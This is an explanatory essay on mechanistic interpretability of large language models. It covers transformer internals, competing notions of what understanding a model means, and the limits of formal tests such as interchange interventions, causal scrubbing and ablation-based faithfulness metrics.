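# What it would mean to understand a large language model, and why interpretability researchers disagree about the goal

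## What is known about a trained language model and what is not

A large language model is a computer program that takes a text and computes the probability of each fragment that could come next. To write an answer, the program picks a probable fragment, appends it and repeats the computation on the longer text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude work this way. Their behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights, or parameters, which an automatic procedure sets during training and which then stay fixed. Anyone with a copy of a model can look up any of its weights, but a complete list of them is far from an explanation of how the model arrives at its answers. Interpretability is the field that tries to provide that explanation.

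### One prompt through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that dates from 2017. Olmo 3 32B, from the Allen Institute for AI, is a fairly ordinary one with about 32 billion weights. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (*Olmo 3*, 2025) published its weights, training data and code, as well as copies of the model saved during training, so it is about as open as a model can be.

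Suppose the prompt is "The dogs in the garden". A good model should give "are" a much higher probability than "is".

The program first cuts the text into tokens, which can be words, punctuation marks or pieces of words with no meaning of their own. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, give the example of a common tokenizer that splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces these with the numbers 359, 71 and 66291. The five words of the dog prompt are common enough that each would probably be one token. A lookup table then turns each token into a vector, which here means a list of numbers. In Olmo 3 32B, each vector has 5,120 numbers.

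These five vectors pass through 64 layers, and each layer has two parts. The first is attention, the only part of a transformer that carries information from one position to another. This example requires attention because the model computes its next token from the vector at the last position, "garden", which is a singular noun, and the plural noun that matters is three tokens earlier.

Each attention layer in Olmo 3 32B contains 40 heads, which work in parallel. A head begins by giving every position up to the current one a share of its attention, and the shares add up to one. It gets them by multiplying the current vector by one matrix of weights and the other vectors by a second matrix, and comparing the results: the better the match, the larger the share. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe what follows in three steps.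 The head multiplies each vector xⱼ by a matrix V, adds up the products in proportion to the shares Aᵢⱼ, and multiplies the total by another matrix O. Its output at position i is therefore

O · Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ · V · xⱼ

The shares determine where information comes from, and the matrices O and V determine what the head passes on. If some head at "garden" gave most of its share to "dogs", and its matrices preserved the information that marks a noun as plural, that information would reach "garden", where the model needs it. The formula does not show whether any head in Olmo 3 does this, so finding out requires experiments.

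The second part of a layer is the feed-forward layer (also called the MLP), which consists of neurons and processes each position separately. In the simplest version, a neuron multiplies the numbers in the vector by its own weights, adds them up and puts the sum through a fixed curve. The resulting number determines how much of the neuron's own output vector the layer adds at that position. Olmo 3 uses a slightly more elaborate neuron that multiplies two such sums together. All the intermediate numbers that a model produces while processing a text are called activations. Unlike the weights, they change from one prompt to the next.

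Each part of a layer adds its output to the vector it receives instead of overwriting it. Apart from some rescaling, the final vector at "garden" is therefore the starting vector plus 64 attention outputs and 64 feed-forward outputs. Elhage and colleagues call this running sum the residual stream. The stream does no processing itself, but every layer takes its input from it, and whatever one layer adds stays there until another layer cancels it. On its own, the starting vector's direct contribution to the final sum can express only which tokens tend to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

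A last matrix converts the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula, the softmax, converts the scores into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(sₖ) / Σₘ exp(sₘ)

where sₖ is the score of token k. The program chooses a token according to these probabilities, say "are", and starts again with six tokens.

### Where the weights come from

The developers of a model choose the number of layers, their width and the order of operations. The weights start out as random numbers, and gradient descent does the rest. The training program runs the model on real text and checks, at every position, how much probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty, or loss, is the negative logarithm of that probability, so it is small when the model gave the right token a high probability. Calculus then yields, for each weight w, the rate at which the loss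 L would change if that weight changed, and the program moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

with η a small number. For Olmo 3 32B the main stage of training used 5.5 trillion tokens in batches of about 8.4 million, which makes roughly 656,000 updates, each to all the weights at once. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* puts the cost of training at six arithmetic operations per weight per token, two to run the model forward and four to work out the corrections. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) thus implies about 10²⁴ operations for this stage. Shorter stages follow, in which developers train the model on worked examples, on pairs of better and worse answers, and on tasks with answers that a program can check.

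Nobody specifies a method for making verbs agree with nouns at any point in this process. The loss falls when the model gives "are" a higher probability in the right places, whichever change to the weights produces that. Developers need to design only the training process, and in almost all cases they do not understand the mechanisms it produces (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*).

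### The gap

For the dog prompt, a researcher with a copy of Olmo 3 can print the 2,900th number in the vector at "garden" after layer 30, and can list every multiplication and addition that produced it. The architecture, the weights and the arithmetic are fully known. Keller and Eisenmann make the same point about the hardware, whose logic gates follow easily understood rules.

Knowing the value of that 2,900th number doesn't tell us what it stands for, and it may stand for nothing by itself. The printout also doesn't show which steps mattered for "are". Olmo 3 32B has 2,560 attention heads, and a model of this kind has far more neurons. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) counts neurons as the number of layers times the width of the feed-forward layer, which gives about 1.77 million for Olmo 3's predecessor, OLMo 2 32B. Most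 of these neurons compute something on every prompt, whether or not it affects the answer.

Researchers have good evidence about where in a model to look for some abilities. Han and colleagues estimated which neurons matter for each of 46 tasks, including subject–verb agreement, in six models of 24 to 123 billion weights. They then took the most important 0.1% of neurons for one language task and replaced their activations with the values from a slightly different prompt. Accuracy on the other language tasks fell by 20.4% on average, while accuracy on reasoning tasks fell by less than 0.5%. But 0.1% of 1.77 million neurons is still about 1,800, and the experiment does not show what each one contributes or how they combine to produce the right verb.

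Third, people mostly do not know what a model would do on inputs nobody has tried. Keller and Eisenmann recount a 2023 experiment by Ullman with GPT-3.5, now an old model. In a classic psychological test, a person finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and the right answer is that this person will expect chocolate. GPT-3.5 got this right. When Ullman made the bag transparent, so that the popcorn was visible, the model did not change its answer. Passing the first version had looked like evidence of an ability that would carry over to the second. Models can also turn out to be more capable than expected. Elhage and colleagues noted in 2021 that developers and users were still discovering capabilities in large models years after training.

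### How large the problem is

Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was the largest model with public weights when it came out in July 2026, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026). The developer's model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion weights in 93 layers. In all but one layer, the feed-forward part consists of 896 blocks, called experts, with 3,072 neurons each. For each token, the model selects 16 of these experts in addition to two others that are always on, so it uses only 104 billion of its weights.

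The number of operations follows from the number of active weights. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) uses the standard rule of two operations per active weight per token, one multiplication and one addition. Mixing positions in attention takes extra operations, which the table leaves out.

| Quantity in Kimi K3 | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
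| Neurons in the selectable experts | 92 × 896 × 3,072 | about 253 million |
| Of these, neurons that one token uses | 92 × 16 × 3,072 | about 4.5 million |
| Operations for one token | 2 × 104 billion | about 208 billion |

Reading the operations for a single token at one per second would take a person about 6,600 years. The next token may use a different set of experts.

Kimi K3 also departs from the simple running sum described above. Its layers form eight blocks, and each layer uses a learned mixture of the finished blocks, the current block and the original token vectors, according to *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026). An analysis that relies on the simple sum would need some changes to apply to this model.

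### Why running the model is not enough

In one sense, anyone with the weights can predict the model perfectly by running it. Leaving aside rounding and the random choice of tokens, a copy with the same weights will always give the same probabilities as the original.

This predicts the output for one input, but only by doing the whole computation. It does not show which general procedure produced the answer. Suppose the model favours "are" after "The dogs in the garden". It may have identified the subject of the sentence, or it may have matched the verb to the first noun. Both procedures give "are" here, but they give different answers on "In the gardens the dog", where the first noun is plural and the subject is singular. Running that prompt would rule out one of the two, but other procedures will fit both results, and somebody has to think of the prompt that separates them.

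Testing a language model on every possible input is infeasible. Kimi K3 has a vocabulary of about 160,000 tokens, so there are some 10⁵² possible prompts of just ten tokens, and the model accepts up to a million. Most of those prompts are gibberish, but Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, argues in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, a 2022 note, that realistic inputs also vary in far too many ways at once to cover. He had once found the idea of covering them attractive but gave it up. For instance, any object can enter a photograph from any side, and the result still looks natural. Natural sentences surely vary in too many ways as well.

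### A program without source code

Olah compares a neural network to a compiled computer program. Programmers write readable source code, and a compiler turns it into a binary that machines can run but people can hardly read. Sometimes the source code is lost, and an engineer has to work out from the binary what the program does. In this comparison, the network's weights correspond to the binary, its architecture to the processor that runs the binary, and its activations to the contents of memory during the run.

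The comparison shows why it might be possible to understand a network without testing every input. A program that adds two numbers has an astronomical number of possible inputs, but a reader can understand its code in a moment because the code is a short description that covers them all. The weights are a finite description too, though a very long one. The comparison also suggests that understanding the weights requires knowing what the neurons represent. A weight that connects two neurons means little without that knowledge, just as an instruction such as y = x + 5 means little to someone who does not know what x and y represent. A network's memory is much harder to divide up than a program's, because a byte usually holds one thing, while many neurons respond to several seemingly unrelated things.

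The comparison with a compiled program fails because, as Olah pointed out in the talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, with a neural network there was "never anything like source code in the middle". Training goes directly from an objective to weights. An engineer with an old binary can be confident that a readable version once existed, because a person wrote it, but nobody can promise that for a language model. Parts of the model's computation may have no description much shorter than the weights themselves.

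Researchers also have no original program to check what they find in a trained model against, so they have to judge an explanation by other means. Google DeepMind's *Tracr* (2023) is a compiler that turns programs written by people, such as ones for sorting a list or checking parentheses, into the weights of a transformer. Researchers can then test whether their methods recover a program they already know.

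Olah guesses that a real network is harder to reverse engineer than the Linux kernel, the core of a large operating system, would be for someone who knew nothing about it. That would make the task hard but not impossible, and he proposes starting with small portions of a network and working outwards.

This kind of work is called mechanistic interpretability, and it explains a model's behaviour by the parts inside it and how they interact. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) describes an ambitious form that aims for a complete specification of the network's computation, possibly as explicit as pseudocode. A behavioural study explains or predicts what a model does from its inputs and outputs alone, as Ullman did with the transparent bag. The outputs include the chain of thought, the reasoning that many current models write out before they answer.

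## What "understanding a model" can mean

Researchers who want to understand a language model may have quite different goals. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, observed that papers often call a model interpretable without defining the word, and concluded that it covers several ideas. According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), researchers in mechanistic interpretability still do not share a formal account of what a "mechanistic description" is. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, list evaluating, predicting and controlling a model's behaviour as aims of the field, and success at one of these need not bring success at the others.

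### Two adding machines

The differences are easier to see in something much simpler than a language model, such as a machine that adds two whole numbers from 0 to 99.

Two engineers each build a machine that adds two whole numbers from 0 to 99. The first machine stores the answers to all 100 × 100 = 10,000 possible problems in a table and looks them up. The second adds the way children learn to at school. It adds the units digits, writes down the last digit of the result, carries a one if the result is ten or more, and then adds the tens digits and the carry. For 89 + 12, it gets 9 + 2 = 11, writes 1 and carries 1, then gets 8 + 1 + 1 = 10, which makes 101. Apart from the carrying rule, this machine needs only 100 stored facts, from 0 + 0 to 9 + 9.

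Both machines answer all 10,000 problems correctly.

### Whether a person can follow the model

Lipton separates transparency, which concerns how a model works, from post hoc explanation, which covers any other information users can get from the model after the fact. Transparency comes in three kinds.

A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. Both adding machines are simulatable. But the size of a model and the work it does for one answer are different measures. Lipton gives the example of decision trees, which can have a huge number of branches although each prediction follows only one. The table takes less work per answer, a single lookup, while the carrying machine stores only a hundredth as many facts. "Reasonable" is vague, but human patience varies by only a few orders of magnitude, and the 208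 billion operations that Kimi K3 needs for one token are far outside that range.

A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. The table is fully decomposable, because each entry is a sum such as "47 + 38 = 85". In other models, the meaning of a part can be misleading. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results, so each weight seems to measure the strength of an association. But the weight that links vaccination to flu risk can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency.

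Algorithmic transparency concerns the learning procedure. For a linear model, mathematicians can prove that training will reach a unique solution. A table filled in by copying worked examples would also qualify, because it is sure to be complete once every pair has come up. Lipton found no comparable guarantee for deep networks, and added that humans lack all three kinds of transparency.

Post hoc explanations include verbal reasons, pictures and similar cases ("this tumour looks like these other malignant ones"). Suppose the table machine also printed working for each answer, such as "9 + 2 = 11, write 1, carry 1". The arithmetic would be correct and would help a customer check the bill, but it would be a false account of how the machine got the answer, because the machine never carried anything. People may be similar, since how someone makes a decision could well be distinct from how they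 explain it. A language model's chain of thought may also fail to describe how the model reached its answer.

Lipton argues that a linear model with enough inputs, an unwieldy list of rules or a very deep decision tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network. He therefore rejects the common generalization that linear models, rule lists and decision trees are understandable and neural networks are not. The adding table illustrates his point. It is the simplest kind of program, but a version for three-digit numbers would need a million entries, whereas the carrying machine would need one more column and no new facts.

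### What the model computes, by which steps, in which parts

The most important difference between the two machines is that they use different methods. Lipton's list doesn't capture this difference, but a scheme from the neuroscientist David Marr does. Marr held in 1982 that fully understanding an information-processing system requires analysis at three levels. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) explains them with a cash register. The computational level covers what the system computes and why. The register adds because the shop needs a total. The algorithmic level covers how the system represents the numbers and which steps it takes. The implementational level covers which physical parts carry out those steps, such as gears or silicon.

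Our two machines are the same at the computational level but differ at the algorithmic level. Two machines that both carry digits, one made of brass and the other of silicon, would differ only at the implementation level.

The choice of representation can mislead an investigator. In binary, 89 is 1011001 and 12 is 0001100. A binary adder also carries when it adds these, but it carries from the eights to the sixteens and from the sixteens to the thirty-twos. Somebody who looked inside for the decimal carry that children learn would not find it, and might wrongly conclude that the machine used a table.

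He and colleagues illustrate Marr's levels with subject–verb agreement in language models. A computational claim is that the model completes sentences grammatically. An algorithmic claim is that it first finds the subject, then works out whether the subject is singular or plural, and then picks the verb. An implementational claim is that a particular set of neurons encodes the subject's number. For the prompt about dogs in the garden, these would be three separate discoveries. In *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) also use Marr's levels to organise techniques from cognitive science that could be used to study these models.

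A researcher can easily fill in the levels without explaining anything. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) warns that, without some interpretation of a trained network, a researcher can only name the embedding vectors as its representations and the entire computation from input to output as its algorithm. That description fits every transformer. Keller and Eisenmann describe a different mistake at the computational level. People tend to think they know what problem a language model solves because they chose the training objective, but many of its abilities were not predictable from the objective, the data and the architecture.

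Researchers also disagree somewhat about what belongs at the bottom level, implementation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, count the matrix multiplications and the hardware as the implementation, so they hold that we already know essentially everything about it. He et al. also include the question of which neurons encode whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural, which a list of the weights doesn't answer.

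### What makes an explanation mechanistic

In philosophy of science, a mechanistic explanation shows how the activities and organisation of a set of parts produce a phenomenon. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) argues that interpretability researchers are ultimately looking for this kind of explanation, and that they would do better if they examined their assumptions about it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give the most explicit definition of mechanistic explanation, with four conditions.

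The explanation must be model-level, meaning that it covers the network itself, which turns a text into probabilities, rather than the surrounding software that chooses tokens or runs other tools. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that this is a limitation, because people deal with whole systems, and an explanation of the network may reveal little about a system in which several models work together.

An explanation must be ontic, meaning it refers to things that are really there. "The carry wheel" qualifies if the machine has such a wheel. "The difficulty of the sum" might help a repairer guess which answers will be wrong, but it doesn't qualify because it isn't a part of the machine.

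The explanation must also be causal-mechanistic, with a continuous chain from cause to effect. This rules out correlations, such as the one between temperature and ice cream sales, as well as appeals to general laws and statements of purpose. Saying that the heart is for pumping blood, or that the adder is for totalling bills, doesn't explain how either one does it.

Finally, the explanation must be falsifiable, meaning some observation could show it to be wrong. If jamming a machine's supposed carry wheel changed none of its answers, that would be evidence against the claim that the machine carries digits.

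These conditions lead to a stricter standard than getting the outputs right. An account is behaviourally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the model. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call it explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate results match as well, so that at each layer i the values sᵢ in the account are close to the model's activations xᵢ. The school method of addition is behaviourally faithful to both of our machines on all 10,000 problems. It is explanatorily faithful only to the machine that carries. (How to measure such a match is a matter for formal tests.)

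We can't discuss a model's intermediate results without knowing what its activations represent. To determine this, Ayonrinde and Jaburi borrow three criteria from Jacqueline Harding. Suppose the carrying machine has a wheel that stands at 1 when there is a carry and at 0 otherwise.

- **Information:** the wheel's position correlates with the property in question, here whether the units add up to ten or more.
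- **Use:** the machine relies on that information, so removing it does damage. Of the 100 pairs of units digits, 45 add up to ten or more, so jamming the wheel at 0 makes 4,500 of the 10,000 answers too low by ten.
- **Misrepresentation:** it is possible to make the wheel wrong. If someone pushes it to 1 during 21 + 34, the machine answers 65 instead of 55.

The table machine meets the first criterion but not the others. An observer who sees which cell is active can work out whether the sum involves a carry, but the machine does not use that fact. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) warns against inferring that a model uses information just because the information is present. It also warns that showing that a part matters does not show what it does, and that knowing each part's function does not show how the parts depend on one another.

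Researchers disagree about whether a network has one correct breakdown into parts. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that the ideal explanation in terms of a network's own structure is unique. Williams and colleagues doubt that there is a "One True Decomposition". They point out that mechanisms in biology contain other mechanisms. For example, a neuron's firing is itself explained by ion channels. Neither level is more real, and which level is useful for studying a network depends on whether a researcher wants to control outputs, explain generalisation or detect deception.

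The two positions are closer than they sound, because Ayonrinde and Jaburi agree that the best explanation for a particular person depends on that person's goals and concepts. They disagree about what to conclude when two methods divide the same model differently. If there is one true breakdown, at least one method is wrong, whereas on Williams and colleagues' view both may be fine. Their pluralism has limits, though. One can describe the carrying machine in terms of digits or the teeth on its wheels, but the table machine does not carry at any level of description.

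### Predicting without understanding

An oracle that predicted every observation correctly without revealing how would not be a scientific theory. *Prediction Versus Understanding in Computationally Enhanced Neuroscience* (Chirimuuta, 2020) takes this point from the philosophers de Regt and Dieks, along with their test of intelligibility. By that test, scientists find a theory intelligible if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without exact calculation. Anyone who knows that our machines add can see that two numbers above 50 will give an answer above 100. If the table held 10,000 random numbers instead, a person could not anticipate any answer without looking it up.

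Chirimuuta applies the test to programs that read intended arm movements from recordings of the brain's motor cortex. An early one, from 1986, assumed that each neuron fires most for one preferred direction, and added up these directions in proportion to the firing rates. A scientist could see at once that strong firing from a "down" neuron and moderate firing from a "left" neuron meant a movement down and slightly to the left. Some of its assumptions were false, including that preferred directions are evenly spread. Recurrent neural networks later outperformed an improved linear method in speed and accuracy, but their builders could not describe even roughly how firing rates related to the intended movement's velocity.

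Chirimuuta concludes that in this kind of work accuracy trades off against understanding. Chirimuuta argues that even if researchers learned to reverse engineer the networks, the networks would still be harder to understand than the older models, because they predict well by approximating a very complicated function.

This argument is about using a network to understand a brain, but a similar problem arises when the goal is to understand the network itself. Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, describe it as a dilemma in which explanations of a deep network seem to be either too complicated to use or false, because a completely correct one would just duplicate the network. They suggest requiring explanations to be true but allowing understanding to rest on simplified models, as long as people know where the simplifications fail. For example, rounding both numbers to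 the nearest ten is a good way to catch a badly wrong total, even though neither adding machine works that way.

The dilemma does not arise for every system. The carrying machine's rule is both short and exact for all 10,000 problems, but a language model may have no such rule.

### Five notions

Out of this work come at least five things that "understanding a model" can mean.

| Notion | What an investigator has to know | For the table machine | For the carrying machine |
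|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting behaviour | What the model will do, by some means other than running it | That it adds | That it adds |
| Stating the algorithm | The steps, and what passes between them | It looks up the pair | It adds units, carries, then adds tens |
| Locating the mechanism | Which parts perform which steps, and how they connect | Which cell holds which answer | Which parts add, and which holds the carry |
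| Being able to intervene | What a change to a part will alter, and what it will leave alone | Changing one cell changes one answer | Jamming the carry lowers 4,500 answers by ten |
| Giving assurances about untried inputs | Why a claim holds for every input of some kind | That all 10,000 cells are right | That 300 cases are right and nothing else affects the answer |

Of the 300 cases, 100 are for the units column, which receives a pair of digits, and 200 are for the tens column, which receives a pair of digits with or without a carry. If both columns handle all their cases correctly, and the machine really consists of these two columns, then every answer is right, including the ones nobody has tried.

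### Which notions imply which

Predicting the answers does not reveal the algorithm, because the two machines give the same answers by different methods. Behaviour can still provide clues, and Williams and colleagues recommend studying edge cases and patterns of breakdown for signs of a particular algorithm. A worn carrying machine that sometimes drops the carry will be wrong by exactly ten, and only on sums that involve a carry, while a table with damaged cells can be wrong anywhere and by any amount. Errors of exactly ten on those sums are evidence of carrying but not proof, because somebody could fill a table with the same errors. Knowing the complete, correct algorithm does allow prediction, although working through it may take as long as running the model.

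Knowing a machine's algorithm is also separate from knowing where in the machine each step happens. From the errors alone, a repairer might infer that the machine carries digits without knowing where it does so. Or the repairer might open the case and find a wheel that matters for 45% of sums, but still not know what the wheel does. Han and colleagues gained this second kind of knowledge when they disabled 0.1% of a model's neurons and hurt its language abilities. A full description of the mechanism, with every part's role and all the connections, does imply the algorithm.

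It is possible to intervene on a system with little understanding of how it works. A shopkeeper can add one to every total a machine produces by attaching a device to its output, without opening the machine. And when an intervention has an effect, the explanation may lie elsewhere in the system. Hu and colleagues report that briefly silencing a certain brain region in zebra finches disrupts singing immediately, but birds with permanent damage to the region recover their song. The sudden silencing had also disturbed circuits downstream.

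Knowing the mechanism does not make every change easy, either. Making 89 + 12 come out as 102 while leaving every other answer the same takes one changed cell in the table. In the carrying machine, if both columns use the same stored facts, changing "9 + 2 = 11" to "9 + 2 = 12" changes 199 answers, because the two digits meet in the units in 100 sums and in the tens in 100, with one sum counted twice. Switching off carrying altogether takes one change in the carrying machine but 4,500 in the table. Which machine is easier to control therefore depends on the change one wants to make.

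Assurance is the hardest to classify. One can check every entry in the table without thinking about algorithms, but a language model has too many possible inputs for that. Some limited assurances are easy to get. For example, if the wheel that displays the hundreds has only the digits 0 and 1, no answer can exceed 199, whatever happens inside.

Other assurances require more than a correct algorithm. The carrying machine could have one extra wire that makes it answer 0 to 73 + 58 and does nothing otherwise. An investigator who has found the carrying mechanism could still predict 99.99% of the answers, point to real parts and show that they work as described. A test on 1,000 random problems would have a 90% chance of missing the faulty one. To rule out the wire, the investigator has to know that nothing outside the explanation can affect the answer. Studying the carry wheel in more detail can't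 establish this, because it depends on the rest of the machine.

Even a complete account of a model may not show whether it is safe to use. Lipton recalls a model of deaths from pneumonia that predicted a lower risk for patients who also had asthma. The pattern in the data was real, but it arose because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively, which an account of the model would not include. A hospital that used the predictions to decide who needed less treatment would have put patients with asthma in danger.

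### Degrees and audiences

All of these notions come in degrees. A prediction can be exact or rough and can cover more or fewer inputs, and an algorithm can be more or less detailed. An assurance either holds or doesn't, but its claim can be stronger or weaker and can also cover more or fewer inputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote Dmitry Vaintrob's remark that "there is only interpreting a neural network at a given scale of precision." They think a rough account may be enough for monitoring or steering a model, while guarantees about a critical system may require a very precise one.

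What counts as a good explanation also depends on who is asking. Beisbart and Räz report that the philosopher Carlos Zednik proposes using Marr's levels to distinguish audiences by the questions they ask. A model's builders mostly ask how it gets from input to output, which calls for an answer at the algorithmic or implementational level. People affected by its decisions are more likely to ask why it made them, a question Zednik places at the computational level. Chirimuuta also holds that intelligibility depends on the skills and background knowledge of the scientists involved.

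Beisbart and Räz point out that people may care about different questions, but whether an explanation answers a given question is objective. For example, whether a till carries digits when it adds does not depend on whether a customer cares.

The dependence on an audience becomes a serious problem if no human audience has the right concepts. Someone who knows only decimal numbers can learn binary and then follow a binary adder. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider the possibility that networks also use "alien concepts", which matter to the computation but which people could not understand even with unlimited explanation. They think mechanistic interpretability depends on a conjecture they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. In its strong form, people can understand everything important to a network's behaviour, given enough time and good tools, and in its weak form they can understand most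 of it. They offer no argument that either form is true.

If both forms were false, the five notions would not all be affected equally. People could not state the algorithm in terms they understood (whether another AI's understanding would be enough is a separate dispute). They could still predict much of the model's behaviour from experience and find changes to its parts that had reliable effects.

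## Formal tests of an explanation and their limits

Suppose a researcher claims that a network trained to add three single-digit numbers, a, b and c, first computes a + b and then adds c. Correct totals are no evidence for this, because a network that first computes b + c and then adds a gives the same totals. To test the claim, the researcher has to change something inside the network and see whether the output changes as the explanation predicts.

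### Moving a value from one run to another

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) describe a standard form of this experiment, which they call an interchange intervention, in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*. They write the explanation as a small program with a named intermediate value, here s = a + b, and pick a location L in the network where s might be stored. They run the network on one input, say (4, 5, 6), and save the activations at L. Then they run it on (1, 2, 3), replace the activations at L with the saved ones, and run the rest of the network. If L holds a + b, the network should now add 9 and 3 and output 12 instead of 6.

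A single success can mislead, though. If L held b + c, the network would add 1 and 11 and also answer 12. Taking the saved values from (4, 5, 9) instead separates the two possibilities:

| What L holds | Answer to (1, 2, 3) with L from (4, 5, 6) | With L from (4, 5, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| a + b | 12 | 12 |
| b + c | 12 | 15 |
| a alone | 9 | 9 |
| a + b + c | 15 | 18 |
| Nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 |

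The program is a causal abstraction of the network if its predictions hold for every pair of inputs and every intermediate value. With digits from 0 to 9 there are 1,000 inputs, so testing each value takes a million swaps. Researchers usually test a sample of swaps and report the interchange intervention accuracy, the share where the network and the program give the same output.

Explanations of real networks tend to pass some tests and fail others. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, trained GPT-2 small, an old 12-layer model from OpenAI, to add three numbers from 1 to 10 (a, b and c) without errors. Up to layer 4 they could locate the three numbers separately, and at layer 11 they could locate only the total. Between those layers, the explanation that the model adds a and b first fitted better than the other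 two orders, probably because the model has access to a but not c when it processes b. But it fitted only some of the swaps. Pîslar and colleagues ask how to interpret an explanation that passes 70% of its tests, since it could be mostly right or completely misleading.

One account, that the model somehow computes a + b + c, did pass every test at every layer, because it doesn't specify the steps. A high score means little without some measure of how specific the explanation is. Pîslar and colleagues use the share of inputs for which an account describes any internal steps, and they let different accounts cover different inputs. On a logic task with 64 possible inputs, single accounts covered at most half of the inputs with perfect accuracy, while one combination covered 75%. The model may use different methods for different inputs, but a combination also becomes easier to fit as more accounts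 are added.

A value such as a + b is rarely the output of one neuron, so researchers also have to search for a map that translates many activations into the program's variables. They nearly always consider only linear maps. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that without such a restriction, and under fairly weak assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm. They also found maps with 100% accuracy for language models with random weights, which had learned nothing, because a flexible enough map can in effect do the computing itself.

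Using linear maps avoids this problem but requires assuming that networks store information linearly. Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence that networks store some information in other ways. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) acknowledges a clear non-linear case in small networks trained to repeat sequences, but says that no large pretrained language model is known to use a variable stored non-linearly. For now the assumption looks reasonable for language models, but the test can't confirm it.

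### Removing what the explanation leaves out

Researchers often explain language models in terms of circuits, which are sets of connected components that supposedly carry out some task. To test a circuit, they usually ablate the rest of the model, replacing the other components' activations with uninformative values, and check whether the model can still do the task.

Causal scrubbing is a stricter version. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, describe it as a way to score claims about what information is present at every part of a model. According to Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, an explanation implies which activations one can replace without affecting behaviour. For example, if the adding network receives (1, 2, 3) and L matters only through a + b, L's activations can come from any input whose first two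 numbers add up to 3, such as (0, 3, 8). The location that holds c can take its activations from (7, 7, 3), and everything else can take them from random inputs. The answer should still be 6. If L also carried information about c that the network used, the 8 in (0, 3, 8) would probably change the answer.

Like the interchange test, causal scrubbing is easy to pass with a vague claim. Someone who claims only that the whole network matters allows no replacements, so the claim cannot fail. Causal scrubbing also takes a lot of computation. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, left it out of their experiments because it treats every path from input to output separately, and the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers. Olmo 3 32B has 64 attention layers and 64 feed-forward layers, and a path can go through or around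 each of them. That makes 2¹²⁸ paths, or about 3 × 10³⁸, even without counting paths through individual heads separately.

### What to put in the place of a removed part

Ablation requires a replacement value, and the result can depend heavily on which one the researcher picks. Suppose the circuit is thought to make the verb that follows "The dogs in the garden" agree with "dogs".

- **Zero.** Setting the other activations to zero deletes everything they carry, including values that are the same for every text and that the circuit may rely on.
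- **The task average.** Averaging over similar prompts ("The dog in the park", "The cats on the roof") deletes only what differs between them, mainly whether the noun is plural. The information that a verb should come next survives.
- **The average over all training text.** This deletes that information too, so the circuit has to supply it.

A common alternative, resampling, takes the activations from one other prompt instead of an average.

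Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, replaced the activations outside the circuit with their averages over training text. They also removed the circuit and left the rest of the network intact, and performance collapsed. Together, the two tests showed that the circuit was both sufficient and necessary for the task. Barez and colleagues write that circuits are rarely sufficient, necessary and small all at once, and that they typically explain 60–80% of the variance in behaviour.

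Miller and colleagues show how much these choices matter with a tiny transformer, compiled from a known program, that reports the proportion of x's among the characters so far. One of its connections carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the connection has to be in the circuit. Resampling replaces the information with an identical copy, so the connection can be left out. Both results are correct, because zero ablation tests whether the model needs the information at all, while resampling tests whether it needs information that varies between inputs.

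They then retested a famous circuit that Wang and colleagues had found in GPT-2 small in 2022. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", the model should continue with "Mary". Let M be the token scores from the full model and F the scores with everything outside the circuit ablated. The measure of faithfulness is

100 × (F(Mary) − F(John)) / (M(Mary) − M(John))

and Wang and colleagues had obtained 87%. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections instead of whole components, which is closer to what the circuit claims, the median rose well above 100%. Other variations lowered the score, and for some single prompts it came to tens of thousands of percent. They also compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same method. So "87% faithful" says little unless the method comes with it.

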